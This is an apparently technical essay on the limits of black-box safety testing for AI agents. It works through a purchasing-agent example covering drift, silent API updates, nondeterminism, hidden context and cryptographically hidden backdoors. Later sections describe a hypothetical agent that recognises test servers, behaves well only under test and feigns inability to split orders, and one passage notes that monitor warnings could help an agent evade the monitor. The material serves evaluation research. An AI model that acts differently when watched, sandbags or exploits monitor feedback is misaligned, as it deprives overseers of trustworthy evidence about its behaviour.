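A third kind of convergence has a known rate. Once a tester has observed at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs, the observed frequency of an event is within ε of its true probability, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 2% and δ = 5%, that is about 4,600 runs. This number does not depend on the unknown probability, so the tester can stop there.

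The first two kinds give no such stopping signal. After 1,000 requests, an agent that never skips approval and one that skips it once in a million requests will almost certainly have the same record. A learner that concludes the agent never skips approval may therefore be right, but cannot confirm it.

### PCML's limit theorem

By Theorem 4, if the vocabulary can express a capability, the distance between its learned and true models is zero "in the limit of infinite samples". The proof uses the law of large numbers to show that, for each state and capability, the observed frequency of every outcome converges almost surely to its probability. There are finitely many states, capabilities and outcomes, so the total distance also goes to zero.

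The theorem does not include a rate of convergence, but one is known for the probabilities. If a capability has at most K possible outcomes in some state, the expected total variation distance after n independent runs is at most ½√(K/n). For ten outcomes and 1,000 runs, this is 5%. No comparable bound exists for the list of possible outcomes, which a safety reviewer usually cares about more, because an outcome can be arbitrarily rare.

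PCML's stopping rule does not close this gap. It stops after twenty queries without new information, which amount to 500 runs. An outcome with a 0.1% chance per run has a 61% chance of never appearing in that many runs. On two highly random test problems, PCML's accuracy improved quickly and then levelled off. Bramblett and colleagues attribute this to PCML having by then discovered every transition the agent could produce. That may be right, but accuracy would also level off if the remaining transitions were rare.

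The law of large numbers also requires every run to come from the same distribution. Bramblett and colleagues build this into their Definition 1, which describes an agent as a function from a starting state and an intent (the aim the tester gives it) to a probability distribution over trajectories. The function does not depend on the date or the agent's earlier runs. In their introduction, they fault earlier methods for being hard to apply to agents whose capabilities evolve or whose decision-making is *nonstationary*, meaning its response probabilities change over time. But such an agent doesn't fit Definition 1 either, unless the environment state includes whatever makes it change.

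*Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) argues that a method of this family can be used on changing systems because it queries the system, converges to the true model and provides a running estimate of the model's accuracy. Querying helps because the tester can query the system again after a change. The convergence result helps less, because the underlying algorithm assumes a stationary system. An accuracy estimate based on answers from before a change describes the old system.

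### When the target moves

Suppose the company has recorded 10,000 requests to version B without a violation. The update then makes B skip approval on 10% of requests. If the company keeps adding to the same count, its estimate after another 1,000 requests is 100 violations in 11,000, or 0.9%. The estimate will eventually approach 10%, but only if B never changes again. If updates alternately introduce and repair the fault at equal intervals, the estimate converges to 5%, a failure rate that no version of the agent ever had.

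The remedy depends on the kind of change. An update happens at a particular moment, so a company that knows the date can set aside the older records and test again. Gradual drift has no such date. A system can also change because of the tests themselves, if it has a memory or learns from experience. (A subject that adjusts its answers to what it expects the observer to do with them is a separate problem.)

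### Updates without notice

Companies that rent a model often do not know when it changes. They send requests to an endpoint, an internet address that usually includes the name of a specific model version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested how stable these endpoints are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints run by ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely first word fragments of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the team compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour windows and counted only large jumps.

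The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, only 42% of endpoints would go a year without one. The rate varied widely, from 2.2 per year at the provider Fireworks to none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the changes affected models with openly available weights, so a company that needs a model that won't change could run one of those itself.

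These changes are only suspected because the team had no independent record to check them against. When it asked providers about some of them, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The test also cannot distinguish a new model from the old one running on new hardware or software.

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on one large gateway return the probabilities this test needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the text of the replies. It searches for short inputs on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied, so that repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and then only one of the words comes back.

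In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Hourly checks would cost about half a dollar per endpoint per year.

An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to repeat the safety tests, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that the system is unchanged. The purchasing agent consists of a language model, its instructions, some tools and ordinary program code. If version B's update put a bug into the code that checks for approval, the language model would still answer "x" as before, and the monitor would raise no alarm. Faults that affect only some requests can also go unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses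 for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### The same model, different outputs

A new response may also be the result of noise. Noise can remain even at temperature zero, the setting at which a language model always chooses the likeliest next word fragment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 word fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

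The cause is that servers process many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round their results, the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Inside a language model, these differences are usually too small to affect the text, but they can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the model then continues from a different word. When the lab used routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower, however. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

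*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that 53.8% of a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems changed in at least one place when the batch size went from 1 to 32. With inputs of 384 word fragments, batches of 8 or 16 changed the underlying numbers at about 54% of steps for one model. With inputs of 512, none of the batch sizes tested changed anything, so someone who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable.

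Customers of hosted models mostly have to accept nondeterministic outputs. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, hosted services do not guarantee determinism, and Anthropic's documentation warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

Varying server load does not by itself prevent convergence. If the company spreads its tests over the same hours as its real requests, the estimated failure rate includes the effect of random variation in load. If it runs all its tests in one burst at night, the runs share similar conditions and are not independent draws from daytime use, so the usual formulas overstate what the tests prove.

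Noise also makes it harder to tell whether an update mattered. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), agents' scores varied so much between runs with identical settings that a gain of three percentage points in a single run could be pure chance. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variance and sometimes increased it. A company that runs its test suite once before and once after an update therefore learns little from a small difference in scores.

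### How much old data to keep

When a system drifts gradually, the tester has to decide how far back to look. A short window of recent observations gives a noisy estimate, and a long one includes observations of a system that no longer exists. Let Δ be the most that the response distribution can change from one request to the next, measured in total variation distance. An estimate from the last m samples then has an error of the order of

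1/√m + mΔ.

The first term is the noise and the second is the drift. If both constants are 1, the sum is smallest at m = (2Δ)^(−2/3), where it equals about 1.9 · Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 10⁻⁶, the best window is about 6,300 samples and the error is about 2%. Collecting more data does not reduce this error, because the extra samples are too old. Halving the error would require the drift to be eight times slower.

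Helmbold and Long began studying this problem in 1991. The work led to a 1998 result by Long for learning a whole class of rules, as Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) recount in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. The error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit. In general, no method can improve on that order.

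The trade-off is milder for a clean test record. If m independent tests all pass and the failure rate rises by at most Δ per request, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/m + mΔ/2

for the failure rate p at the end of the tests. At 95% confidence and Δ = 10⁻⁶, the best choice is about 2,450 tests, which supports a limit of about 0.25%. Without drift, the company could reach any limit it liked by testing for longer. With drift, this argument never gets below 0.25%, and the limit rises again once testing stops. After another 10,000 requests it is about 1.25%. A certificate for a drifting system should therefore have an expiry date.

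To set that date, someone has to know Δ, which cannot be determined from a test record. Version B shows no change until its update, then changes by ten percentage points in a single step. Allowing for such a step would require Δ = 0.1, and the error formula would then give 88%. Using a small Δ therefore means assuming that nobody will make a sudden change, during the tests or afterwards. The company might get its provider to commit to this in a contract.

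Mazzetto and Upfal consider it unrealistic to assume a known bound on drift, and their method works without one. It starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the window, comparing the estimates from the shorter and longer windows at each step. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the system has probably changed and the method stops. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies a similar idea to probabilities over a list of outcomes, the kind of estimate used in a Markov chain.

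On version B, the method would eventually drop the records from before the update, but it would keep using them until it had enough later requests to detect the difference. Its error is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of an upper bound for the best possible window. That bound depends on the unknown drift, so the company would know that it had used its data well but not how accurate the result was. The method also assumes independent observations, and it gives no information about changes after the last one.

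### Repairing an old model

After a change, a tester can learn a new model from scratch or try to repair the old one. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents a repair method called DAAISy. Its example is a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery before an update, but needs a full one afterwards. DAAISy starts with the old model and a short record of the updated agent's behaviour. It finds the conditions and effects that the record puts in doubt, marks them as unknown, and queries the agent in a simulator to settle each one.

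In the experiments, the record was a single trace of ten actions. When half of the old model was wrong, DAAISy needed an average of 61 queries in the largest of six test domains. An earlier method that does not use the old model needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. In the smallest domain, the figures were 6.5 and 15. The number of queries DAAISy needed grew with the amount of change, so small updates took few queries to assess.

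The savings come at the expense of accuracy, because DAAISy does not investigate parts of the old model that the record leaves unchallenged. When the whole model had changed, the repaired version was at least 50% correct in every domain, whereas the earlier method, which queries everything, ends up with a fully correct model. Suppose the company applied the same idea to version B. Ten requests after the update would all go through with approval 35% of the time, and the repair would then leave the rule "payment requires approval" in place. (DAAISy itself would need changes for this, since it assumes that actions have fixed results.)

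Lost abilities are harder to detect than new ones, because a record of successful actions does not show what the agent can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues detect them by putting the agent into an "optimal" planning mode, in which it always takes the shortest route to a goal. If the old model contains a shorter route than the one the agent took, some action on the shorter route must have changed. But an agent that took a detour for any other reason would also appear to have lost an ability. They also note that some finite set of observations would make the repaired model completely correct. As with identification in the limit, a tester who had collected that set could not know that they had.

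### Resetting the simulator and resetting the subject

PCML's simulator can return to its initial state or any earlier one, so the tester can repeat each query 25 times from the same starting point. In the grid world, a reset puts the keys back and locks the doors, but it may not reset the agent. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may start the next run with a note that a door is open, although the simulator has just locked it.

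Suppose the purchasing agent keeps a log of its past decisions and treats an order as approved in advance once managers have approved 20 similar ones. A tester submits the same order 25 times, restoring the company's purchasing database after every run but not clearing the agent's log. The agent asks for approval 20 times and then pays five times without it. A learner that treats the 25 runs as independent would estimate a 20% chance of unapproved payment, but the chance was 0% for the first 20 runs and 100% for the rest. If the company then deploys this agent, the agent will pay for such orders without approval from the first day, whereas an untested copy would ask for approval at first.

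To reset the subject, the tester has to restore everything that can influence its next response, including its instructions, notes, conversation history and any weights that learning has changed. A company that runs the agent on its own machines can do this by restoring a snapshot saved before each test. A customer of a hosted service may not be able to if the provider stores memories or trains the model on customers' conversations.

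A full reset makes the runs comparable, but it can also hide the change in behaviour. If the tester clears the log before every run, the agent always asks for approval, and the resulting model describes only an agent that has just started work. The tester could instead start each run with a log that has filled up in real use, and include the number of similar past approvals in the abstraction. The model could then show the switch after the twentieth approval, but somebody would first have to suspect that the log mattered.

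## Behaviour that depends on hidden context

Version C of the purchasing agent never changes, but a company can easily mistake it for an agent that changes as it works, such as one that keeps a log of past approvals. C is *context-sensitive*, which means that it responds to a feature of the situation that the behavioural model does not record, in this case the sender.

### A new agent or a new mix of requests

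Suppose the agent gets approval for every request until the end of June, and from 1 July pays 10% of requests without it. Perhaps the provider installed version B's update that day. Or perhaps the agent has been version C all along, and the company opened its ordering system that day to suppliers, who now send 10% of the requests. If the log records only whether each request was reviewed, approved and paid, both explanations predict the same logs with the same probabilities, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart.

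The two versions call for different remedies. If the agent is version B, the company should set aside the records from before July, test again, and ask the provider to restore the old version. If it is version C, restoring the old version changes nothing, and the old records still correctly describe how the agent treats colleagues. The company should then start recording the sender and keep suppliers' requests away from the agent. A method that shortens its window whenever the record shifts would treat both cases alike. For version C, it would discard good data and estimate a 10% failure rate that holds only until the share of suppliers changes again.

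The company could settle the question by resending 100 of its colleagues' requests from June. Version B would skip approval on about ten of them, and version C on none.

Researchers who study learning from a stream of examples have long known about this problem. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes a learner that keeps a window of recent examples but also stores its old rules. When its predictions get worse, it tries the old rules again in case an earlier context has returned. In one example, a program moves work between overloaded and idle computers. It sees only the lengths of the queues, but what counts as overloaded depends on the kind of work in them. *Extracting Hidden Context* describes a method that sorts a finished record into contexts within which one rule holds. Both approaches need contexts that last for a while. They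 would help if suppliers' requests arrived in long blocks, but not if they arrived one at a time among other requests.

The line between change and context depends partly on how one describes the system. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a sequence of changing environments is equivalent to one large fixed environment with a hidden state. In that sense version B is a fixed agent too, and its hidden state includes the update. The practical difference is whether a tester can go back. The company can write a supplier's request on any day, but it can't test the June version once the provider has withdrawn it. The paper gives the example of health records that span decades, where nobody can revisit the earlier years.

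A fixed system can also stay in one context permanently, which *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) distinguishes from change over time. Suppose each branch office chose a setting when it installed the agent, and the agent skips approval wherever the setting is "fast". The estimated failure rate at any one office converges, but a million requests there contain no information about offices with the other setting.

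### How wrong an estimate from random tests can be

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how much error a hidden cue can cause in an estimate of risk. A *trigger* is an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Let t be the share of triggers among test inputs and u their share among inputs in use. Loss is again measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. The tester draws m random inputs from the test mix, sees only the responses, and estimates the average loss in use.

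The proof, like the one about hidden intervals, compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers:

1. In use, the average losses of the two systems differ by uL.
2. With probability (1 − t)^m, none of the m test inputs is a trigger. The two systems then produce the same record, so the tester gives the same estimate for both.
3. For at least one of the systems, this estimate lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values. There it is off by at least uL/2.
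4. If both systems are equally likely, the tester is on the wrong side at least half the time. The expected error is therefore at least ½ · (uL/2) · (1 − t)^m, or

(uL/4)(1 − t)^m.

No method of estimation can have a smaller expected error than this on both systems.

Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs (t = 10⁻⁶) and half of real inputs (u = 0.5), and the unsafe system fails on every trigger and nowhere else (L = 1). After 100,000 tests, (1 − t)^m is still about 0.905, and the unavoidable error is about 11 percentage points. The same argument supports twice that figure, because the errors on the two systems always add up to at least uL. A tester who reports a failure rate of zero is right about the safe system and off by 50 points on the unsafe one, while a tester who reports 25% is off by 25 points on both. By the rule of three, 100,000 clean tests support a failure rate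 of at most 0.003%. That bound holds for the test mix, but the unsafe system fails on half of its real inputs.

To meet at least one trigger with probability 1 − η, a tester needs about

ln(1/η)/t

random tests. For t = 10⁻⁶ this is 3 million tests at 95% and 4.6 million at 99%. (If the cue is a sign of the test itself, t is zero and no number of tests is enough.) Meeting a trigger shows that the behaviour exists, but to turn that into a failure rate in use, the tester also has to know u, which the test results do not contain.

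The damage comes from the difference between t and u. If the company tests version C on a random sample of its real requests, t and u are both 1%, and the bound cannot exceed a quarter of a percentage point.

### When the tester chooses the questions

A tester does not have to sample at random. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers. In the worst case, their expected error is at least

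(tL/4)(1 − mt).

This bound is proportional to t, whereas the bound for random tests was proportional to u. With the same numbers as before, the new bound is about 0.0000002, roughly half a million times smaller than 0.11.

This is because the proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so each input is a trigger with probability t and earlier answers don't reveal where the others are. Any input the tester tries therefore has a chance t of hitting a trigger. But users' inputs also hit a trigger with probability t on average, so the system almost never fails in use, and a tester who reports a failure rate of zero is nearly right.

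Srivastava acknowledges that this construction cannot produce a large gap between testing and use, but is less careful in the paper's abstract, claiming that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such models when tests are expected to contain few triggers. A reader could take this to mean that even clever questioning is useless when the gap is large, which the theorem does not show.

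For a large gap, Srivastava uses a separate theorem that rests on a cryptographic assumption. A *trapdoor one-way function* f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the system is a pair (x, p), and the pair is a trigger if f(p) = x. In use, someone with the key calculates the matching p for every x, so every input is a trigger and u is 1. A tester who tries random pairs will almost never find a trigger. The theorem also requires that the tester cannot compute f, because otherwise the tester could make a trigger by picking any p and calculating x = f(p).

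A long secret password can hide behaviour as well as cryptography can from a tester limited to a modest number of queries, as the combination lock of Peled and colleagues shows. Cryptography matters more when the tester can also read the program.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism in a model that lets someone who knows a secret control the model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company can then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

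One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The dishonest trainer adds such a check to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal output. In the purchasing example, an invoice number could contain the signature.

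This construction works for any classifier. If one-way functions exist, as nearly all modern cryptography assumes, no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Reading the code doesn't help find such an input, because the public key can only be used to verify signatures, not to produce them. Reading it may still reveal the signature check, which this construction doesn't hide.

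Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read all the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it is possible for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer and random weights:

| Model | What the proof assumes is hard | From whom it hides the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any classifier | Reversing one-way functions | Testers who can only send queries |
| Cosine network with random features | Finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions | Testers who can read all the weights |
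| ReLU network with random features | Finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data | Testers who can read all the weights |

For both networks, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Neither proof covers large language models.

Recent work on lattices has not undermined the cosine result, whose 2022 proof relies on unstructured lattices. Anthropic released a quantum attack on certain structured lattices in November 2026, but according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the company reported no better attack on unstructured ones.

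Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note a different weakness in the cosine backdoor. It gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find manipulations that are at least as strong. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and does give the owner an advantage. The owner has a secret pattern that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, even though the output should change. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell a network with this backdoor from one built honestly. Honestly built networks of this type also contain such patterns, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently.

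The result holds when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

### Finding or removing a backdoor anyway

These theorems concern whether a model contains a backdoor. Judging whether one particular input is a trigger can be easier. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and alters the function on that trigger and at most a small share of other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

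The defender can learn from random examples what the function usually does, predict its output on the given input, and raise an alarm if the actual output differs. To reduce errors, the defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. This works if the share of inputs on which the function was altered is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions, and it is efficient if the class is efficiently PAC learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could also choose the trigger could make the original and altered functions look interchangeable.

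Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user draws a random number r, has the program compute x + r and y − r, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps fails at most 15% of the time, so the answer is right in at least 55% of attempts, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right. An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer for one particular x and y gains little, because the program hardly ever receives that pair.

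The paper extends this idea to models that predict labels, using only queries. It assumes nothing about the suspect model, but it assumes that the true labels nearly follow a suitable mathematical form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The right response to a free-text purchase request has no known form like this.

The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are less well hidden than those in the theorems. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, which makes t larger than the attacker intended. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests detection methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method ranked candidate strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour, and it recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.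 Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered it, and instead found general-purpose strings that broke the model's safeguards.

Other methods examine the model's internals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for poisoned training examples the model has memorised. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

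*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. A clean model is trained to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on triggers and on prompts with related meanings. The method ranks prompts by this difference. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was enthusiastic about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 means that all relevant prompts come first, the ranking for this model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a model with a literal code word as its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to their pool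 of 518 groups, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method requires access to the suspect model's internal activations, so a company that only rents its agent cannot use it.

### A probe of known quality

Srivastava's last main theorem also assumes inside access. A *probe* reads the model's internals and flags inputs that it classifies as triggers. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that it flags, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. If the probe flags a share q of real inputs, the trigger rate in use is

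u = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

According to the theorem, about 18 · ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) samples are enough to estimate the average loss in use to within r, with probability 1 − η. The trigger rate in testing no longer appears in this formula.

This requires samples from real use and precise knowledge of the probe's accuracy. Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 99% and the probe flags 1.5% of real requests. The formula then gives a trigger rate of about 0.5%. But if α₀ is really 98.5%, all the flags could be false alarms and the trigger rate could be zero. Measuring α₁ also requires examples of the trigger.

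The proof also corrects for the probe's errors in a way that does not always give the right average losses. If every input has a loss of 0.5, α₀ is 99% and α₁ is 90%, the corrected loss on triggers is about 0.55 instead of 0.5, however large the sample. A better correction is possible, but the constant 18 is not reliable as it stands.

It is also unclear how much the probe adds to the estimate. With γ = 0.98, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula requires about a million samples. A company that can judge the outcomes of real requests could get the same accuracy without a probe by counting failures in about 18,400 of them. If it can judge outcomes only in testing, it has to encounter triggers there to learn how much damage they do, so the number of random tests it needs again depends on t. A probe is more useful for choosing which real requests people should inspect.

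Some probes are very accurate under controlled conditions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a planted trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger when they selected those features. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that predicted imminent misbehaviour in deliberately backdoored models without any examples of the trigger. They scored a triggered case higher than an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Neither result gives the value of α₁ for an unknown trigger in a different model.

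### Planted triggers and ordinary rare contexts

One objection to this whole line of work is that its worst cases require someone to sabotage the model. Ordinary training does not produce signature checks, and Srivastava agrees that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The objection is strong against the trapdoor and signature results, where someone has to build the mechanism and then send the right inputs.

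It is weaker against the bound for random tests, which requires only that a context be rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that encounters snow on few of its test drives and then goes to a customer who lives where it snows all the time. If one test drive in 1,000 is snowy, 500 random drives have a 61% chance of including no snow. If they include none, a clean test record contains no information about how the car will do on this customer's trips, even though nobody planted the snow.

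Training can also produce hidden conditions that no attacker planted. Microsoft warns that "benign failures" in a model's development could cause behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a widely used Chinese model, for censorship of sensitive political topics. Their best ranking scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

Still, snow is a much easier problem than a secret signature. Engineers know about snow and can test the car in it. They can also compare the share of snowy trips in their test data with the share in customers' data before anything goes wrong. The car's driving probably gets worse gradually, so light snow would give a warning, whereas the theorem assumes normal behaviour until the trigger appears. Supplier requests are similar to snow, since anyone who listed the possible senders would think of suppliers.

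The difficult cases are contexts that nobody lists, such as a particular currency combined with a scanned attachment. Deliberate tests will find these only by luck. Random samples of real requests will include them, but only about as often as they occur in normal use.

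## Where the guarantees assume a cooperative subject

Version D of the purchasing agent skips approval when it is not being tested, a condition that testers cannot add to their list of test conditions. The assumption that an AI system is cooperative combines several premises, and most guarantees need only some of them.

### Four premises

A subject can cooperate by *attempting the task* the tester sets. This matters mainly for claims about what the subject cannot do. An agent that breaks into a server once is able to do so, whatever its motives. If it fails a hundred times, the tester must assume it tried in order to conclude that it can't.

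A cooperative subject may also give *truthful answers*, which matters only where the tester relies on what the subject reports. In the L* example, the answer to a membership query was whether the agent had paid, which the tester can read from a bank statement. If the tester uses the agent's own log instead, the guarantee also depends on the log being accurate. QACE gets its list of capabilities from the agent. Verma and colleagues do not regard this as restrictive, because a system has to reveal its instructions to be usable. But their method would never test a capability that the agent left off the list.

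Many proofs also assume that the tester can reset the subject, which depends more on access than on the subject's disposition. Resetting does not help with version D, which recognises the test server afresh in every run. Resetting may even make the test easier to recognise, since an agent with an empty log can infer that it is probably not in ordinary use.

Finally, the subject may be *observation-independent*, which means that it responds in the same way whether or not the input is a test. This premise links test results to later use. Let d be the total variation distance between the mix of requests in testing and in use, and let g be the largest total variation distance between the subject's responses to the same request in the two settings. Then

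failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + d + g.

A tester can reduce d by sampling requests more realistically. For an observation-independent subject, g is zero. If version D always skips approval in use, g is 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. Test results alone contain no information about g.

### One record, three subjects

Suppose a company draws 1,000 requests at random from its real mix and resends them on a test server. Ten end in payment without approval. The testers also ask the agent 100 times to get a large order past the bank's limit by splitting it into small ones, and it fails every time. Three quite different subjects could have produced this record:

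- An indifferent machine: a conventional script that skips approval when an invoice number ends in 00 and contains no code for splitting orders.
- A careless helper: an agent that tries to follow its instructions but forgets approval about once in 100 requests, and makes mistakes when it tries to split an order.
- A strategist: an agent that recognises the test server, lets a few payments through without approval there, and pretends that it cannot split orders. In use, it skips approval on half of all requests.

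From the ten failures, the company can state with 95% confidence that the rate of unapproved payment is at most about 1.7%. This limit holds for the careless helper and for the script, even though the script has no concern for the company's interests. For the strategist, it holds only on the test server. The calculation requires independent requests and a fixed failure probability, but the reason for the failures doesn't matter.

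A guarantee can also fail when the system means well both in tests and in real use. Suppose the careless helper concentrates harder when it notices a test, so that it forgets to ask for approval on 1% of test requests and 3% of real ones. The 1.7% limit then doesn't hold in real use.

The 100 failed attempts to split an order are different because here the company wants to know what the agent could do. By the rule of three, the helper's chance of success is at most 3% when someone asks in the same way. Since the helper was trying, its failures are also some evidence that it can't split orders, at least with those instructions. The script cannot split orders at all. The strategist did not try, so its failures are no evidence of inability. If an observation-independent agent always refused, the tester could predict its refusals in use but would also not know what it could do if it stopped refusing.

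### Which step of each proof fails for version D

Version D responds one way in tests and another in use. Each proof about learned models refers to a single true model. The proofs remain valid if "true" means "as tested", but when someone applies their results to the system in use, a particular step in each proof no longer holds.

Bramblett and colleagues define PCML's target as the distribution over what may happen when the system "attempts to achieve" an intent. The proofs hold whether or not the system tries, since a system that ignores or refuses an intent also produces some distribution of outcomes. But a user who reads the result as a list of capabilities is assuming that the system tried. If it deliberately leaves a door locked, PCML correctly records that the door stayed locked, but the user may wrongly conclude that the system could not open it.

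Bramblett and colleagues write soon afterwards that they observe runs from this distribution "via the simulator", which matters more for version D. Their definition of an agent does not specify whether a run happens in the simulator or in use. The appeal to the law of large numbers in the proof of Theorem 4 fails for version D, because the observed frequencies converge to the probabilities in the simulator and not to those in use. Given unlimited data, PCML would assign unapproved payment a probability of zero.

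QACE has some protection against a single feigned failure. It runs each query several times and counts the goal as reached if the agent reaches it even once. If the agent fails to carry out an instruction, QACE tries again from another state instead of discarding a candidate model. Neither measure helps against version D, which gets approval in every test.

L* records one answer per input sequence in its observation table and treats that answer as true. Its proof requires that two sequences with different rows lead to different states. If version D recognises every test, its answers all follow one fixed pattern and this step holds. The equivalence query fails instead, because the tests that replace it compare the diagram with D's behaviour on the test server, and the two agree. If D recognises only some tests, the same sequence may end in payment on one occasion and not on another. Two rows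 can then differ even though their sequences lead to the same state. L* adds states that do not exist, and the limit of m equivalence queries no longer applies. Inconsistent answers may therefore reveal an agent that recognises tests imperfectly.

The corresponding words in ProbGuard are "the (unknown) ground-truth DTMC", where DTMC stands for discrete-time Markov chain. Wang and colleagues' proof first shows that, with enough traces, every estimated transition probability is close to the true one. It then works out how much these small errors can affect the probability of staying safe, and finally combines the two results. The first step fails for Version D. As traces from before deployment accumulate, the estimated chance of going from "reviewed" straight to unapproved payment approaches zero, but in use it is 100%. The error therefore approaches 100 percentage points, and the later steps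 are only valid if it is small.

Wang and colleagues are right that their estimate does not depend on how the agent selects its actions, so it does not require the agent to cooperate. Of their two interventions, stopping the agent does not require cooperation either, but warning it does, because the warning is only text added to its prompt, which the agent can ignore. The warning contains the safety rule at risk, the current abstract state, and the transition that led to the alarm, with its estimated probability. This information could help a careless but cooperative agent correct its plan, but it could also help an agent trying to evade the monitor find out what the monitor can detect.

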